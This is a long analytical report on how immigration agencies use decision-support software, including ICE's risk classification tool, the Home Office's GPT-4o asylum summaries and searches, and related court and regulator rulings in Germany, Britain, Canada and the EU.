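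Across all versions of the tool from 2012 to 2016, ICE detained about 81 per cent of 454,891 people without bond. Koulish and Evans blame a punitive culture among officers, and an official who helped design the tool told them that field managers had resisted it. The law also explains much of the figure. In Koulish and Evans's random sample of cases, more than 54 per cent of detained people were in expedited removal or had returned after an earlier deportation. An article by the American Immigration Council, an advocacy organisation, summarises earlier research arguing that mandatory detention laws kept the tool from working in most cases.

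### Removing release as an option

In early 2017, the new Trump administration told ICE to arrest people regardless of risk. Koulish and Evans report that supervisors overrode about 15 per cent of recommendations for people with a low public safety risk in February and almost 40 per cent in May. On 5 June, ICE changed the tool so that it could no longer recommend release for anyone, and the override rate dropped.

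Koulish and Evans conclude that the officers had in effect trained the algorithm through their overrides. The timing fits this explanation, but it would also fit if the new administration's policy had influenced both the officers and the people who maintained the software.

Hausman (2025), in *Risk Assessment as Policy in Immigration Detention Decisions*, used this sudden change to measure the recommendation's effect on decisions. He compared decisions made shortly before and after 5 June, assuming that the people ICE arrested and its other policies did not change abruptly on that date. Releases, including releases on bond, fell from around 10 per cent of decisions to around 5 per cent. This is some of the best evidence that a recommendation can change real decisions about migrants, because earlier comparisons could not separate the tool's influence from the officers'.

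After the change, the tool recommended detention for people it would previously have recommended releasing. Officers overrode only slightly more detention recommendations than before, although they should have overridden many more if they had been judging each case independently. Supervisors also became more likely to overrule officers who proposed release.

Before the change, Hausman found, officers had overridden well over half of the release recommendations but almost none of the detention recommendations, so they were not trusting the software blindly. The Dutch police officers in the experiment were similarly selective, following advice that matched their intuition. ICE officers may also have favoured detention out of obedience, since they answer to supervisors who may want more of it. Judges who decide on bail in criminal cases, by contrast, are independent. In one study that Hausman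 cites, judges overrode 12 per cent of release recommendations and more than half of detention recommendations.

ICE changed the flight risk scores at the same time, so Hausman could not tell how much of the effect came from removing the release option. Because his data lacked nationality and race, he also could not check whether some groups lost more than others.

In 2018, the New York Civil Liberties Union sued ICE over the change. According to the website techyes (2018), the group argued that the tool now recommended detention for everyone and that an officer had to override it to release anyone. This claim slightly overstates the change, because the tool could still refer a case to a supervisor, but Hausman found that it recommended detention in more than 90% of cases.

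The organisation also obtained ICE's detention data for New York, which Koulish, Evans and Calvo (2020) analysed in *Disappearance of Discretionary Detention*. Koulish and Evans later reported from these data that ICE had detained without bond about 40 per cent of people with low flight and public safety risks in 2013, and 100 per cent by 2018.

### What an agreement rate can and cannot show

Agreement with the tool later became very high. HSToday reports that a 2024 audit by the DHS inspector general found that ICE released 11,754 of the 339,478 people the tool had recommended for detention in the financial years 2022 and 2023. Supervisors therefore followed 96.5 per cent of these recommendations.

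A high agreement rate does not prove that officers' decisions are good. Suppose a tool recommends one of two outcomes in each of 1,000 cases and is right in 900. Two groups of officers each review all the cases and override 50 recommendations, so both groups agree with the tool 95% of the time. The first group overrides only wrong recommendations and so corrects half of the tool's errors. The second group overrides 50 at random, which on average means 45 correct recommendations and 5 wrong ones.

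| | Careful officers | Random officers |
|---|---|---|
| Recommendations followed | 950 | 950 |
| Agreement rate | 95% | 95% |
| Tool's errors corrected | 50 | 5 |
| Tool's errors left in place | 50 | 95 |
| New errors introduced | 0 | 45 |
| Wrong final decisions | 50 (5%) | 140 (14%) |

The two groups have the same agreement rate, but the random officers make nearly three times as many wrong decisions. They also do worse than the tool would have done alone. If *e* is the tool's error rate, *o* is the share of recommendations that officers override, and *q* is the share of those overrides that correct an error, then:

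- final error rate = *e* + *o*(1 − 2*q*)

Overrides improve the result only when *q* is above one half, meaning that officers are right in more than half of the cases where they disagree with the recommendation. The agreement rate alone gives *o* but not *q* or *e*, and the same would be true of a count of acceptances and rejections in IPIC.

An agreement rate sets an upper limit on how many errors officers have corrected. ICE supervisors released 3.5 per cent of the people the tool had recommended for detention. If the tool was wrong about more than 3.5 per cent of them, some people who should have been released stayed in detention.

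The tool's error rate is hard to measure. ICE can check whether the people it released absconded or committed crimes, but it can't observe what the people it detained would have done if released. Its records therefore show mistaken releases but not unnecessary detentions, which gives an officer who wants to avoid blame a good reason to choose detention.

The auditors' figures also suggest that the tool had come to recommend detention for nearly everyone. ICE assessed about 337,900 people over the two years, slightly fewer than the number of detention recommendations, although the totals may count repeat assessments differently. A supervisor learns almost nothing from a recommendation that is almost always the same, so following it is weak evidence that the supervisor trusts the tool or agrees with the recommendation.

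The auditors were worried about the releases and examined a sample of 266. In 190 (71 per cent), officers and supervisors had not sufficiently justified departing from the recommendation. The sample contained no detentions, which supervisors do not have to explain. The auditors also noted that ICE had classified 11,608 of the people it released as high flight risks, but that label may be weak evidence about an individual's risk if a recent date of entry was still enough to produce it.

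### Discretion that override rates miss

Officers can also influence the recommendation before it appears. They enter most of the information for the flight risk score, and they decide whether someone belongs to a gang. Under the 2015 rules, gang membership added 9 points, enough to produce a high public safety risk rating and a recommendation of detention without bond. An officer could base the gang finding on a tattoo or the word of an untested informant. ICE's training manual describes a man who had been close to a gang in his teens but had since distanced himself to support his siblings, and it instructs officers to score him as a member. A supervisor who accepts the resulting recommendation is counted in the statistics as agreeing with the software, although a colleague's judgment produced the score.

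Officers also decide whether to record a vulnerability. Koulish and Evans found that officers had recorded one in only 6 per cent of assessments, although the list of vulnerabilities included being a victim of persecution and being the main carer for someone else. They argue that this must be too low for a population with many asylum seekers. Recording a vulnerability often did not prevent detention. According to DHS figures, ICE detained 63 per cent of vulnerable people whom the law did not require it to hold.

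The override rate excludes cases in which the tool makes no recommendation and refers the decision to a supervisor. These made up about 22 per cent of cases in each of the three periods that Koulish and Evans compared. A supervisor could detain everyone in this group without giving a reason, and none of these decisions would count as overrides. An agency could therefore lower its override rate by having the tool refer more of the disputed cases.

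Some errors in the software are hard for officers to notice. Evans and Koulish found that the tool classified an offence as requiring detention when the law makes it only a ground for deportation. The offence was violating a protection order, a court order that typically protects a victim of domestic violence. An officer could catch the error only by knowing that the statute does not require detention. The person affected was also unlikely to catch it, because ICE did not give the assessment to them, their lawyer or the immigration judge.

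### Differences between offices

Agencies' best argument for such tools is that officers without them treat similar people differently. ICE told Congress's audit office that some field offices automatically detained people encountered after a drink-driving offence, while others set a standard bond of $25,000. Someone who could afford the bond could therefore be detained or released depending on where ICE arrested them. A common set of scores could reduce this difference, and if ICE published the scores, lawyers on both sides could argue about them.

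ICE gave up much of this advantage from the start by telling supervisors that the tool did not replace local bond policy. Evans and Koulish criticise the decision because it let geography continue to determine who was detained. ICE faced a real dilemma, since DHS also wanted a person to remain responsible for each decision. But a supervisor who applies a blanket local rule exercises no more judgment about the individual than the software does.

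Offices also differed in how often they used the tool. The 2024 audit found that officers had not assessed a third of the people ICE detained in the 2023 financial year, down from 43 per cent the year before. Newark and New York had assessed everyone, whereas Denver had assessed 24.7 per cent. Officers in San Antonio told the auditors they understood that every person in custody needed an assessment. In Houston, where the rate was 31.1 per cent, officers said each office could "do things their way".

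In January 2017, ICE disbanded the office responsible for the process and did not reassign its work, leaving nobody in charge. The tool lost its release option five months later. After the audit, ICE agreed to put a new office in charge and write formal rules on when to use the tool and how to justify departing from its recommendations.

Common rules would make the offices' procedures more alike, but consistency alone is a poor measure of quality. In New York, ICE treated low-risk people most consistently when it detained all of them. To find out whether the tool reduces unjustified differences, ICE could give the same invented files to supervisors in Denver, Houston and New York, with the recommendation attached for half of them. It could then compare how much the supervisors' decisions differed with and without the recommendation, and ask them to explain their detentions as well as their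 releases.

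## Evaluations of AI summaries in British asylum cases

British asylum officers now use two AI tools. Asylum Case Summarisation (ACS) condenses the transcript of an asylum interview, which can run to more than 50 pages. Asylum Policy Search (APS) answers typed questions about an applicant's country by finding and summarising the Home Office's own country information. Neither tool gives advice, unlike IPIC, which proposes the next step in an enforcement case. ICE recorded how often supervisors departed from its software's advice, but nobody can calculate such a figure for ACS or APS.

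According to Open Rights Group's *The Use of ChatGPT in Asylum Decisions*, published in October 2026, both tools run on GPT-4o, a language model from OpenAI. The Home Office gave APS to all asylum officers from July 2025 and ACS from April 2026. It wants officers to spend less time getting back into a case after the interview and finding the relevant passage in the country information. New officers find the second task especially slow.

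### How a summary can steer a decision

Nadia, an invented applicant, says on page 9 of her transcript that police held her for two days in 2022 after a protest and released her when her uncle paid them. On page 31, in answer to a question about her brother, she mentions that the same policemen came looking for her in March 2024. She fled that April.

Suppose ACS produces this summary: "The claimant attended a protest in 2022. Police detained her for two days and released her without charge. She left the country in April 2024." Every sentence may be true, but the summary omits the second visit, so Nadia appears to have lived undisturbed for two years before leaving. It also omits the bribe that secured her release, and "without charge" suggests that the police had lost interest in her. An officer who relied on this summary might reasonably doubt that she was still in danger and refuse her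 claim.

The summary contains no recommendation, so the officer has nothing to override, and the refusal would look like the officer's own judgment. This is an error of omission, a form of automation bias, because the officer has no prompt to look for the visit on page 31. An invented fact is easier to catch, since an officer who wants to quote it in the decision letter will look for it in the transcript and not find it.

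Reading the summary first may add to the problem, because an officer may then read the transcript with a two-year gap already in mind. In the Spanish experiments, wrong advice similarly skewed people's initial answers when they saw it first.

APS can also omit relevant information. For example, it might report that people in Nadia's country can usually turn to the police for protection but leave out a paragraph about protesters. However, its answers include references, so an officer can open the country note and read the text around the passage. The ACS summaries in the pilot had no page references because the designers wanted to keep the pilot technically simple.

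### The 2024 pilots

The Home Office's *Evaluation of AI trials in the asylum decision making process* (2025) describes separate pilots of the two tools. In each pilot, some officers used the tool and a comparison group did not.

| | ACS | APS |
|---|---|---|
| Period | May–June and September–October 2024 | October–December 2024 |
| Officers with the tool | 60, then 45 | 50 |
| Officers without it | 15, then 15 | 30 |
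| Cases logged with the tool | 334 | 270 |
| Cases logged without it | 95 | 214 |
| Survey responses analysed | 26 | 39 |
| Interviews with users | 11 | 10 |
| Average time saved per case | 23 minutes | 37 minutes |

Officers using ACS reviewed transcripts 32 per cent faster. This implies that the comparison group took about 72 minutes per transcript and the ACS users about 49. APS users saved about 12 minutes before the interview and 25 minutes when writing the decision.

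The officers recorded these times themselves. The Home Office picked the offices because they were available, and its evaluation does not mention assigning officers to the groups at random. If quicker or keener officers ended up with the tools, part of the time saved was due to the officers rather than the tools. The APS result is somewhat stronger, since its comparison group was larger and the two groups had a similar mix of nationalities and reasons for claiming asylum.

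A technical specialist checked each ACS summary for accuracy before any officer saw it. The specialists removed 9 per cent of the summaries because they were inaccurate or lacked information, and officers handled those cases in the usual way. The pilot therefore tested ACS combined with human checks, and the 23-minute figure excludes the time spent on those checks.

#### Decision quality and confidence

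Assessors reviewed a sample of decisions from each pilot and upheld similar shares with and without the tools. None of the faults they cited in the ACS cases related to the tool. The Home Office concluded that neither tool had improved or harmed decisions.

The ACS pilot was too small to support this conclusion. The Home Office does not report how many decisions the assessors reviewed. Even if they had reviewed all 429 logged cases, and about half the decisions in each group had been satisfactory, the difference in that share between the groups would have had a margin of error of about 11 percentage points. Summaries could therefore have made one decision in twenty unsatisfactory without a detectable difference between the groups. The Home Office acknowledges that the numbers were too small to test fully whether outcomes differed between groups of applicants.

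In the ACS survey, 77 per cent of respondents said the summary helped them understand the case quickly, but only 42 per cent said it gave the right amount of information. Six of the 26 respondents (23 per cent) were not fully confident in it, although specialists had already approved the summaries they were judging. The Home Office discarded the survey from the second phase because only six officers had answered. For APS, 79 per cent of respondents were confident that its answers represented the country notes accurately and 5 per cent were not, but only 54 per cent said they would keep using it.

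No officer interviewed about ACS felt that a summary had influenced a decision. This is weak evidence, because officers could not report missing a fact if they never learned it had been left out of a summary.

### What the live checks found

Once ACS was in general use, specialists no longer screened every summary. Open Rights Group spent six months using freedom of information requests and questions from two members of parliament to ask how the Home Office was checking them. Electronic Immigration Network's *Open Rights Group raises concerns over Home Office AI asylum tools* gives the figures from the group's full report. Between April and July 2026, Home Office experts checked 203 summaries, and 22 per cent failed. They examined 56 summaries at a second stage, and 30 of those failed.

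Illingworth (2026) reports in *The Home Office Is Using AI to Summarise Asylum Interviews* that 139 summaries passed the first stage and 45 failed, which leaves 19 with no stated result. Summaries go to the second stage if they fail the first or if someone flags them, so at least 11 of the 56 that reached it had not failed the first.

The first-stage failure rate is 45 / 203, or 22.2 per cent. If the experts chose the summaries at random, the standard error for a failure rate *p* in a sample of *n* is:

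- √(*p*(1 − *p*) / *n*) = √(0.222 × 0.778 / 203) ≈ 0.029

The 95 per cent interval extends 1.96 standard errors either side of the estimate, from about 16 to 28 per cent. Leaving out the 19 unexplained summaries would raise the estimate to 24.5 per cent.

The second stage may matter more than this margin. If reviewers rechecked every failed summary at that stage, only 30 of the 203 still failed, which is 14.8 per cent, with an interval from about 10 to 20 per cent. Open Rights Group reports both 22 and 15 per cent as shares of summaries not fit for use. The 15 per cent figure is the better estimate if the second reviewers were more careful than the first, and the 22 per cent figure is better if they were more lenient. The Home Office has not explained which was the case.

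#### Three in every thousand

Open Rights Group calculates that the experts checked 0.3 per cent of the summaries. The number of summaries is not public, so the group used an estimate of 70,000 cases, based on an average of 17,515 a month over four months. That estimate is probably too high, because not every case the Home Office handles in a month has a new interview to summarise, and the Home Office's *Asylum*, a written answer to Parliament of 28 April 2026, described ACS as "not yet fully operational". If there were 20,000 summaries, the experts would have checked about 1 per cent.

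The share of summaries checked has little effect on how well the failure rate can be estimated, because a random sample of 203 is about as informative about 70,000 summaries as about 20,000. The share matters a great deal for protecting applicants, since a check can only stop a faulty summary if someone reviews that summary. In the pilot, specialists caught faulty summaries before they reached an officer. In live use, at least 99 per cent of summaries reached officers without an expert check, on either estimate of the total.

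In April 2026 the Home Office told Parliament that experts were still testing APS after its introduction. By August, the minister Anna Turley had confirmed that this testing had ceased, according to the Electronic Immigration Network. The Home Office logs every question officers put to APS, so it could still check past answers.

### Comparing 22 per cent with 9 per cent

Open Rights Group says the live failure rates are significantly higher than the pilot's 9 per cent. Chance is unlikely to explain the whole gap between 9 and 22 per cent. If the pilot covered about 350 summaries, the confidence interval for its rate is only 6 to 12 per cent. The gap between 9 and 15 per cent is of borderline statistical significance.

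Ruling out chance does not show that ACS got worse, because the two checks measured different things.

| | Pilot | Live checks |
|---|---|---|
| Selection | Every summary | 203 summaries, method unpublished |
| Grounds for failure | Inaccurate, or information missing | Not useful for orientation, or a consistency score of 2 or below |
| Omission of key facts | Enough for removal | Scored, but not a ground for failure |
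| Seriousness of errors | Unpublished | Unpublished |

The live rate of 22 per cent would overstate the problem if the experts picked long or complicated interviews, and understate it if they picked whatever was quickest to check.

In a disclosure that Illingworth quotes, the Home Office says a summary fails if experts consider it "not useful as a case-orientation aid" or give it a low score for factual consistency. A low score for relevance, one of the five criteria on the marking form, does not fail a summary, even though relevance covers whether the summary left out the most important facts from the interview.

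Nadia's summary could therefore pass the live standard, since it is consistent with the transcript and an expert might well find it useful for orientation. In the pilot, the missing visit should have been enough to remove it. The live standard is more lenient about omissions, so the true increase in faulty summaries could be larger than the reported increase. It is also stricter about usefulness, and could fail an accurate but rambling summary that the pilot would have kept.

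A count of failures also gives a misspelt village name the same weight as an omitted arrest. The Home Office already has a better scale for asylum decisions, which separates minor errors, significant errors and errors that could change the outcome. If it applied this scale to summaries, readers could tell whether most of the 45 failures were serious.

The model may have changed as well. OpenAI released GPT-4o in May 2024, the month the pilot began, and the Home Office has never named the model it used. A newer model might make fewer mistakes, so the failure rate applies only to this deployment.

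### The Home Office's reply and the inspectors' findings

The Home Office responds to these concerns by saying that officers make the decisions and the tools only assist them. In *Asylum* (Norris, 2026), a written answer, the minister then responsible stated that officers cannot use ACS to decide a claim and must read all the evidence and case notes. ACS has no function for granting or refusing asylum, but an officer could still read the transcript less carefully than the summary.

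Norris cited the Home Office's general quality checks when asked how it keeps faulty summaries away from officers. These checks cover whether officers considered all the documents, but they examine the decision rather than the summary. An assessor who read Nadia's whole transcript could notice that the refusal ignored the second police visit, but would have no reason to trace the mistake to ACS.

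*An inspection of asylum casework* (Tuckett, 2026) found that the general checks are also under strain. Tuckett is the Independent Chief Inspector of Borders and Immigration, whose office examines the Home Office's work. Inspectors calculated that 54 per cent of sampled asylum decisions were satisfactory in the year to October 2025, while the Home Office put the figure at 62 per cent. The target was 75 per cent. The Home Office's routine checks are meant to cover 2 per cent of decisions.

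The inspectors surveyed officers in summer 2025, and 84 per cent of the 252 who answered this question said senior managers prioritised quantity over quality. Officers were leaving at a rate of 42 per cent a year, typically after about 11 months in the job. These conditions explain why the Home Office wants the tools, but they also make a shortcut attractive and the instruction to read everything harder to follow.

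The inspectors found that APS varied in effectiveness and reliability. They also found that some officers had used Copilot and ChatGPT improperly in interviews and decision letters, although managers said they had dealt with these cases. In the survey, 95 officers had used APS, 38 had used other AI tools, and only six had used ACS, which was not yet in general use. Officers' use of other AI tools is an argument for keeping an approved one, because some officers might turn to chatbots that nobody monitors if the Home Office suspended ACS and APS, as Open Rights Group demands.

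The survey's ratings of AI tools are less useful because the question did not separate APS from Copilot, and 138 officers rated the accuracy of tools they had used although only 110 had reported using any. Of the 138, 52 per cent agreed that the information was accurate and relevant, and 15 per cent disagreed.

The Electronic Immigration Network reports that the Home Office accepted the inspectors' three recommendations. They concern workplace culture, decision quality and learning from mistakes, and none is specific to AI. Nobody had independently inspected the tools by 12 October 2026, when Open Rights Group called on the Home Office to request an inspection from the Chief Inspector. The Home Office also planned no independent audit because, it said, the tools were still at an early stage.

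### Finding what is missing

Without rereading the transcript, an officer can notice an omission only by remembering the interview. Many officers could do so. In the inspectors' survey, 73 per cent said their unit always or often used the "interview-decide" model, in which the officer who holds the interview also decides the claim. A day after the interview, Nadia's interviewer might remember the policemen's second visit, but probably not after two months and forty other interviews. If the interviewer has left the Home Office, the officer who takes over the case has no memory of the interview to rely on.

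Nadia is the person most likely to spot the gap, but the Home Office doesn't tell applicants about the summaries. Illingworth points out that applicants can correct the transcript but cannot see the summary. Lawyers raised related legal concerns in a March 2026 opinion for Open Rights Group. Sending applicants the summary along with the transcript would let them object before the decision, although an applicant without a lawyer or good English might struggle to do so.

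Officers can report a bad summary to a dedicated inbox, which received seven reports in four months. Even if ACS had produced only 10,000 summaries in that time, a failure rate of 15 per cent would mean 1,500 bad ones. Officers may have noticed many of these without reporting them, but seven reports are no evidence that officers reliably catch what the experts catch.

Page references would let an officer check each statement in the summary within seconds, and several officers in the pilot said that the lack of references limited the time they saved. But references would not help officers notice facts that the summary left out. For these omissions, the software could highlight the parts of the transcript that the summary does not draw on, so that officers knew where to read most closely.

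#### What happens to the 23 minutes

Ministers say that ACS saves 23 minutes per case and that officers still read every document. Illingworth objects that the pilot measured time spent reviewing transcripts, so officers save time only to the extent that the summary replaces the transcript. This is mostly right, although an officer who knows the outline of a case can read the details faster, and one who read the transcript last month may need only a reminder, as some pilot users reported. Still, a cut from 72 minutes to 49 is large when officers also have the summary to read. Some officers probably skipped or skimmed pages, and the Home Office did not record which pages they read.

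Having specialists check every summary, as in the pilot, would protect applicants better but take more time than ACS saves. To find omissions, a specialist has to read the transcript, which would take 36 minutes even at twice the speed of the comparison group, while ACS saves 23 minutes. Checking more summaries during the routine reviews of decisions would take less time, because the assessor should already have the transcript open.

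The government's public claims assumed the full saving of 23 minutes per interview. Campbell reports in *The Home Office’s new “ChatGPT-style” LLM tool is riddled with mistakes*, written for the campaign group Foxglove, that the government told the media the technology would save "44 years of time". That is about 70,000 hours, at 1,600 working hours a year. To save that much, ACS would have to summarise more than 180,000 interviews.

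The number of decisions has not risen so far, despite the saving. According to Open Rights Group's analysis, reported by the Electronic Immigration Network, the Home Office made about 42 per cent fewer initial asylum decisions per month after April 2026 than in the same period of 2025, and the average wait between interview and decision grew by 29 per cent. Staff losses, policy changes or a different mix of cases could all have caused this, so the figures do not show that ACS slowed officers down. With a longer wait, officers remember less of the interview when they decide, and so depend more on the summary.

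## Court and regulator decisions

Nobody outside the Home Office has yet traced a refusal to a faulty interview summary. Courts and regulators could try, because they can make an agency hand over its files. So far they have mostly found that agencies skipped a legally required step, and have rarely examined how much a tool's output influenced the officer.

### The German phone judgment

In May 2019, a woman from Afghanistan applied for asylum in Germany with her daughter. She had no passport, but she gave BAMF an Afghan identity document without biometric data, a marriage certificate and a certificate from the Afghan embassy in Athens. Staff told her to unlock her phone, copied its data in less than an hour and stored the resulting report. A BAMF lawyer released the report 13 days later, and BAMF refused her claim in August. She sued with support from the Gesellschaft für Freiheitsrechte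 (GFF), and her lawsuit eventually concerned only the phone search.

The law at the time allowed BAMF to evaluate a phone only if no milder means could establish identity and nationality. BAMF argued that copying the data was not yet evaluation, so it was enough to check this condition before releasing the report. The Bundesverwaltungsgericht rejected this argument in February 2023. Applicants have to give up their access code only for a lawful evaluation, so the conditions must already be met when staff ask for the code. On the day staff asked the applicant for hers, BAMF had her three documents, the register checks and an interpreter whom staff could have asked about her speech, but it had not considered these first. The demand for the code was therefore unlawful, and so were the copying, the report and its release.

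The judges could reach this result from the dates in the file, without deciding whether the report was accurate or had affected the refusal. They remarked that BAMF had apparently never used the report to resolve any doubt about her identity. They also set a low bar for the tool's usefulness, requiring only that a phone not be wholly unsuitable as evidence, and accepted the lower court's finding that phones usually hold plenty of relevant data.

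*Like Handing My Whole Life Over* (2023), an analysis by Francesca Palmiotto and Derya Ozkul on Verfassungsblog, reports that 67.6 per cent of reports on applicants' phones in 2022 contained nothing usable. The Gesellschaft für Freiheitsrechte puts the share at 73.2 per cent for the first half of 2023 and says that only 2 to 3 per cent of past evaluations contradicted the applicant.

German law normally requires people to challenge a procedural step together with the final decision, but the court made an exception because the phone readout intruded on the woman's privacy, which is separate from her right to asylum. It also let her sue after BAMF had returned the phone, since otherwise hardly anyone could bring such a case. Someone who objects to a name report would find it harder to show a separate intrusion, and would probably have to challenge the asylum decision itself.

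According to Verfassungsblog, Britain's High Court had reached a similar conclusion in March 2022, when it ruled that the government's blanket policy of searching migrants and seizing their phones broke both domestic law and the European Convention on Human Rights.

#### How parliament responded

The German government responded to the judgment by changing the statute. Its bill, printed by the Bundesrat (2023), separates readout from evaluation and applies the test of milder means only to evaluation. The bill also requires BAMF to document each readout, evaluation and deletion in the asylum file, which gives lawyers a record to look for.

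Parliament passed the law on 18 January 2024. The Bundestag's *Gesetz zur Verbesserung der Rückführung* (2024) lists pages of amendments to the bill, none to the phone rule. In February 2024, BAMF instructed staff to extract data from phones as early as possible, ideally at first registration. The court had stopped this practice a year earlier, although BAMF has since switched to selecting individual cases.

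GFF calls the amendment an attempt to get around the judgment. The amendment does have that effect, but the court had interpreted a statute, and a parliament may change a statute if it dislikes the interpretation. The 2023 judgment did not settle whether the new version satisfies the constitution and EU law. In BfDI's *Stellungnahme zum Entwurf eines Gesetzes zur Verbesserung der Rückführung* (2023), the federal data protection commissioner told parliament that constitutional concerns remained. GFF also cites a 2024 EU Court ruling on official access to mobile phones, which GFF reads as requiring a court's approval. Review by BAMF's own lawyer would not meet that standard.

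GFF complained to the commissioner in February 2021, according to its *Refugee Phone Search*. More than four years later, the commissioner was proposing only a warning over one readout and did not share GFF's view that the statute itself breaches data protection law. GFF wants a ban on all readouts under the present law.

Other courts have accepted phone readouts. In January 2026 the Verwaltungsgericht Bayreuth (2026) found an order lawful under a parallel rule in the Residence Act for people without a passport whom the authorities want to deport. The man had written on the receipt that he agreed to the seizure, and had added his unlock code. But he had a legal guardian, to whom the authority never sent the order, so his written agreement is weak evidence that he consented freely.

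### The visa tool that never reached judgment

From 2015, the Home Office sorted visa applications with a "streaming tool" that rated each one green, amber or red. Nationality was one factor, and the Home Office kept a secret list of nationalities that raised the rating. An officer decided every application, but red ones received closer scrutiny. The Chief Inspector of Borders warned in 2017 that the tool's rating could in practice determine the decision.

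The Joint Council for the Welfare of Immigrants, a charity, sought judicial review of the Home Office's use of the tool, with help from the campaign group Foxglove. They argued that the tool discriminated by nationality and reinforced its own results, because past refusals helped to put a nationality on the list, which led to more refusals. In August 2020, before a hearing, the Home Office agreed to stop using the tool and redesign the process, but it did not accept the allegations.

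This was a quick and complete success for future applicants. However, it produced no ruling on whether a ministry may use nationality to decide which applicants to examine more closely, and IPIC still lets managers filter cases by nationality. No judge examined how officers had treated the colour ratings either. That would have required comparing similar applications with different ratings. If officers refused many more of the red ones, the rating was probably affecting the outcome as well as the order of work.

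### Chinook in the Canadian Federal Court

In *Haghshenas v. Canada* (2023), an applicant who had been refused a work permit argued that the decision came from artificial intelligence in the form of Chinook, a spreadsheet tool. Justice Brown dismissed the challenge. The evidence was that an officer had made the decision. The judge accepted that artificial intelligence had assembled some of the input but considered this irrelevant, because a court reviews whether the procedure was fair and whether the decision is reasonable in light of the record.

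BC Injury Law's *Federal Court Greenlights Use of AI to Write Legal Decisions* overstates the result, since the judge did not find that software had written anything. *Aye-Aye to AI* (2023), a bulletin from the law firm Fasken, is more accurate because its subtitle refers to the "assistance" of AI. Even that may overstate AI's role, because Canada's immigration department says that Chinook contains no AI. The judge and the department described the same tool differently, but the outcome of the case did not depend on which of them was right.

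A court that judges a decision by its reasons can correct a software-related error if the error appears in those reasons. If an officer ignores a letter explaining a bank deposit, for example, the court can set the refusal aside without knowing that the officer used a spreadsheet. This kind of review works poorly when software influenced the officer's choice between two reasonable decisions. An officer could reasonably approve or refuse a visitor with modest savings and a steady job, so a court that asks only whether the refusal was reasonable will uphold it, even if the software affected the choice.

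The court record may also lack evidence of what Chinook did. The Canadian Immigration Lawyers Association (CILA) describes an earlier case, *Ocran* (2022), in which the completeness of the record was at issue because the department had not kept the Chinook spreadsheets. The department filed a sworn statement on this question, but the court dismissed the case on other grounds without settling it. Lawyers have continued to raise Chinook since *Haghshenas*, but courts have generally wanted to know what it did in the particular case, which an applicant can seldom show without the spreadsheet.

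### Three EU rulings on automated scores

Three judgments of the EU Court of Justice examine in more detail how people and software share a decision. They concern air passengers and credit scores, so they apply only partly to migration officers.

*Ligue des droits humains* (2022) arose from a challenge to Belgium's law on airline passenger data. Software compares the data with police databases and preset criteria for terrorism and serious crime, and an official must review each match. The Court upheld the underlying EU rules but read them narrowly, partly because European Commission figures showed that at least five out of six people flagged by the software had been flagged wrongly. States must give reviewers clear and objective criteria and require them to document their checks, and authorities must prefer the reviewer's result to the software's. The Court also ruled out self-learning systems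 that can change their own criteria, because it might be impossible to explain a match to the passenger or a judge.

An officer who handles a hit from the ETIAS screening rules is in nearly the same position as these reviewers. A traveller could argue that the same standards apply because the Court derived them from fundamental rights. This would be an argument by analogy, since the Court was interpreting a law on crime and forbade states to use this passenger data to control borders or irregular migration. The ban on self-learning systems would probably not apply to DIAS, because BAMF trains the models and the software does not change them during use.

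*SCHUFA* (2023) concerned when a score is itself a decision. A German bank had refused a woman a loan after the credit agency SCHUFA supplied a poor score. EU data protection law restricts decisions that rest solely on automated processing and have legal or similarly serious effects. SCHUFA argued that it only produced the score and that the bank made the decision. The Court held that calculating the score counts as the decision if the bank "draws strongly" on it. Otherwise the customer would be left unprotected, because the bank could not explain the score and the agency would not have to.

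Whether this covers a recommendation to a migration officer depends on how closely the outcome follows the recommendation. In the credit case, an insufficient score led to a refusal almost every time. BAMF tells officers to question the applicant about a contradictory dialect result and weigh all the evidence. Under those instructions, a decision would fall well short of drawing strongly on the result. A better test would be how often BAMF's decisions follow the dialect result, but the government has not published that figure. Migration cases also usually involve no second organisation. BAMF both runs the software and makes the decision, so the gap in legal protection that worried the Court is smaller, though the broad reading of "decision" could still apply.

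A high agreement rate would help an applicant make this argument, even if the officers had been careful. The agency would need records of the officers' checks to answer it. Even if the applicant won, the agency might still be able to use the tool, because the law permits automated decisions that a statute authorises with suitable safeguards.

In *Dun & Bradstreet Austria* (2025), a mobile phone company had refused a customer a contract costing 10 euros a month after an automated credit check. The Court held that she was entitled to an explanation of the procedure and principles used to reach the result from her data. Neither a formula nor a description of every step would be sufficient, but it might be enough to tell her how far different data would have changed the outcome. If the company invokes a trade secret, it must submit the information to a court or regulator, which weighs the company's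 interest in secrecy against the customer's right to an explanation.

For Karim, such an explanation might show that speaking for two minutes about a different picture would have changed the result from Iraqi to Levantine Arabic. That would be more useful to him than the probabilities. The trade-secret rule would also weaken refusals like the German government's, which cited the developer's intellectual property when parliament asked about the name tool. But the right the Court interpreted applies only to automated decisions. If Karim's officer really makes the decision, BAMF can respond that the right does not apply, so Karim would first have to win the argument from *SCHUFA*.

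None of the three rulings binds British agencies. British courts may take EU judgments made after 2020 into account but do not have to follow them.

### A reprimand for records that staff could not correct

Britain's data protection regulator, the ICO, has reprimanded the Home Office over an identity system, on grounds that did not depend on automated decision-making. ICO's *Home Office reprimanded after personal information failings at UK border* (2026) reports that the Home Office replaced its border watchlist platform with a new system called Helios on 2 October 2024. Under the old system, a dedicated team corrected errors in real time. Helios draws on records held elsewhere, so only the owner of the source data can correct them, and the Home Office had not set up a dedicated way for staff to report mistakes.

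In the new system's first ten days, staff sent 87 correction requests to the old team, which could no longer change the records. The Home Office also told staff to leave personal information out of their reports, which made it almost impossible to identify whose record was wrong. A temporary reporting system started only in October 2025. At the initial rate, more than 3,000 requests would have accumulated by then, although a new system's first days may be worse than usual. The ICO found that inaccurate data had led to people being wrongly detained for extra checks, and reprimanded the Home Office in November 2026.

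A border officer at a Helios terminal could see that an alert concerned the wrong person and override it, but could not stop it from appearing again when the same traveller came back. The regulator could establish this without asking what any officer had been thinking, because the documents made clear that there was no correction procedure.

### The complaint about IPIC and GPS tags

Privacy International complained to the ICO on 18 August 2025 about the Home Office's use of IPIC and the tagging tool. *Complaint against the UK’s automated recommendation tools in immigration operations* argues that the Home Office does not coherently explain to migrants what the tools do with their data, reuses data collected for other purposes, and collects data disproportionately. It also argues that human review is so limited that some decisions may in effect be automated. The group blames inconsistent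 guidance and "design nudges" that encourage officers to accept recommendations.

Computer Weekly's *ICO investigates lawfulness of algorithms used in immigration enforcement* reports that the 94-page submission includes a request for an enforcement notice to stop the Home Office from processing data with the two tools. The article cites Home Office figures showing that officers used the tagging tool for more than 1,700 reviews over 80 days in 2023. That is about 21 a day, but whether officers were rushed depends on how many shared the work.

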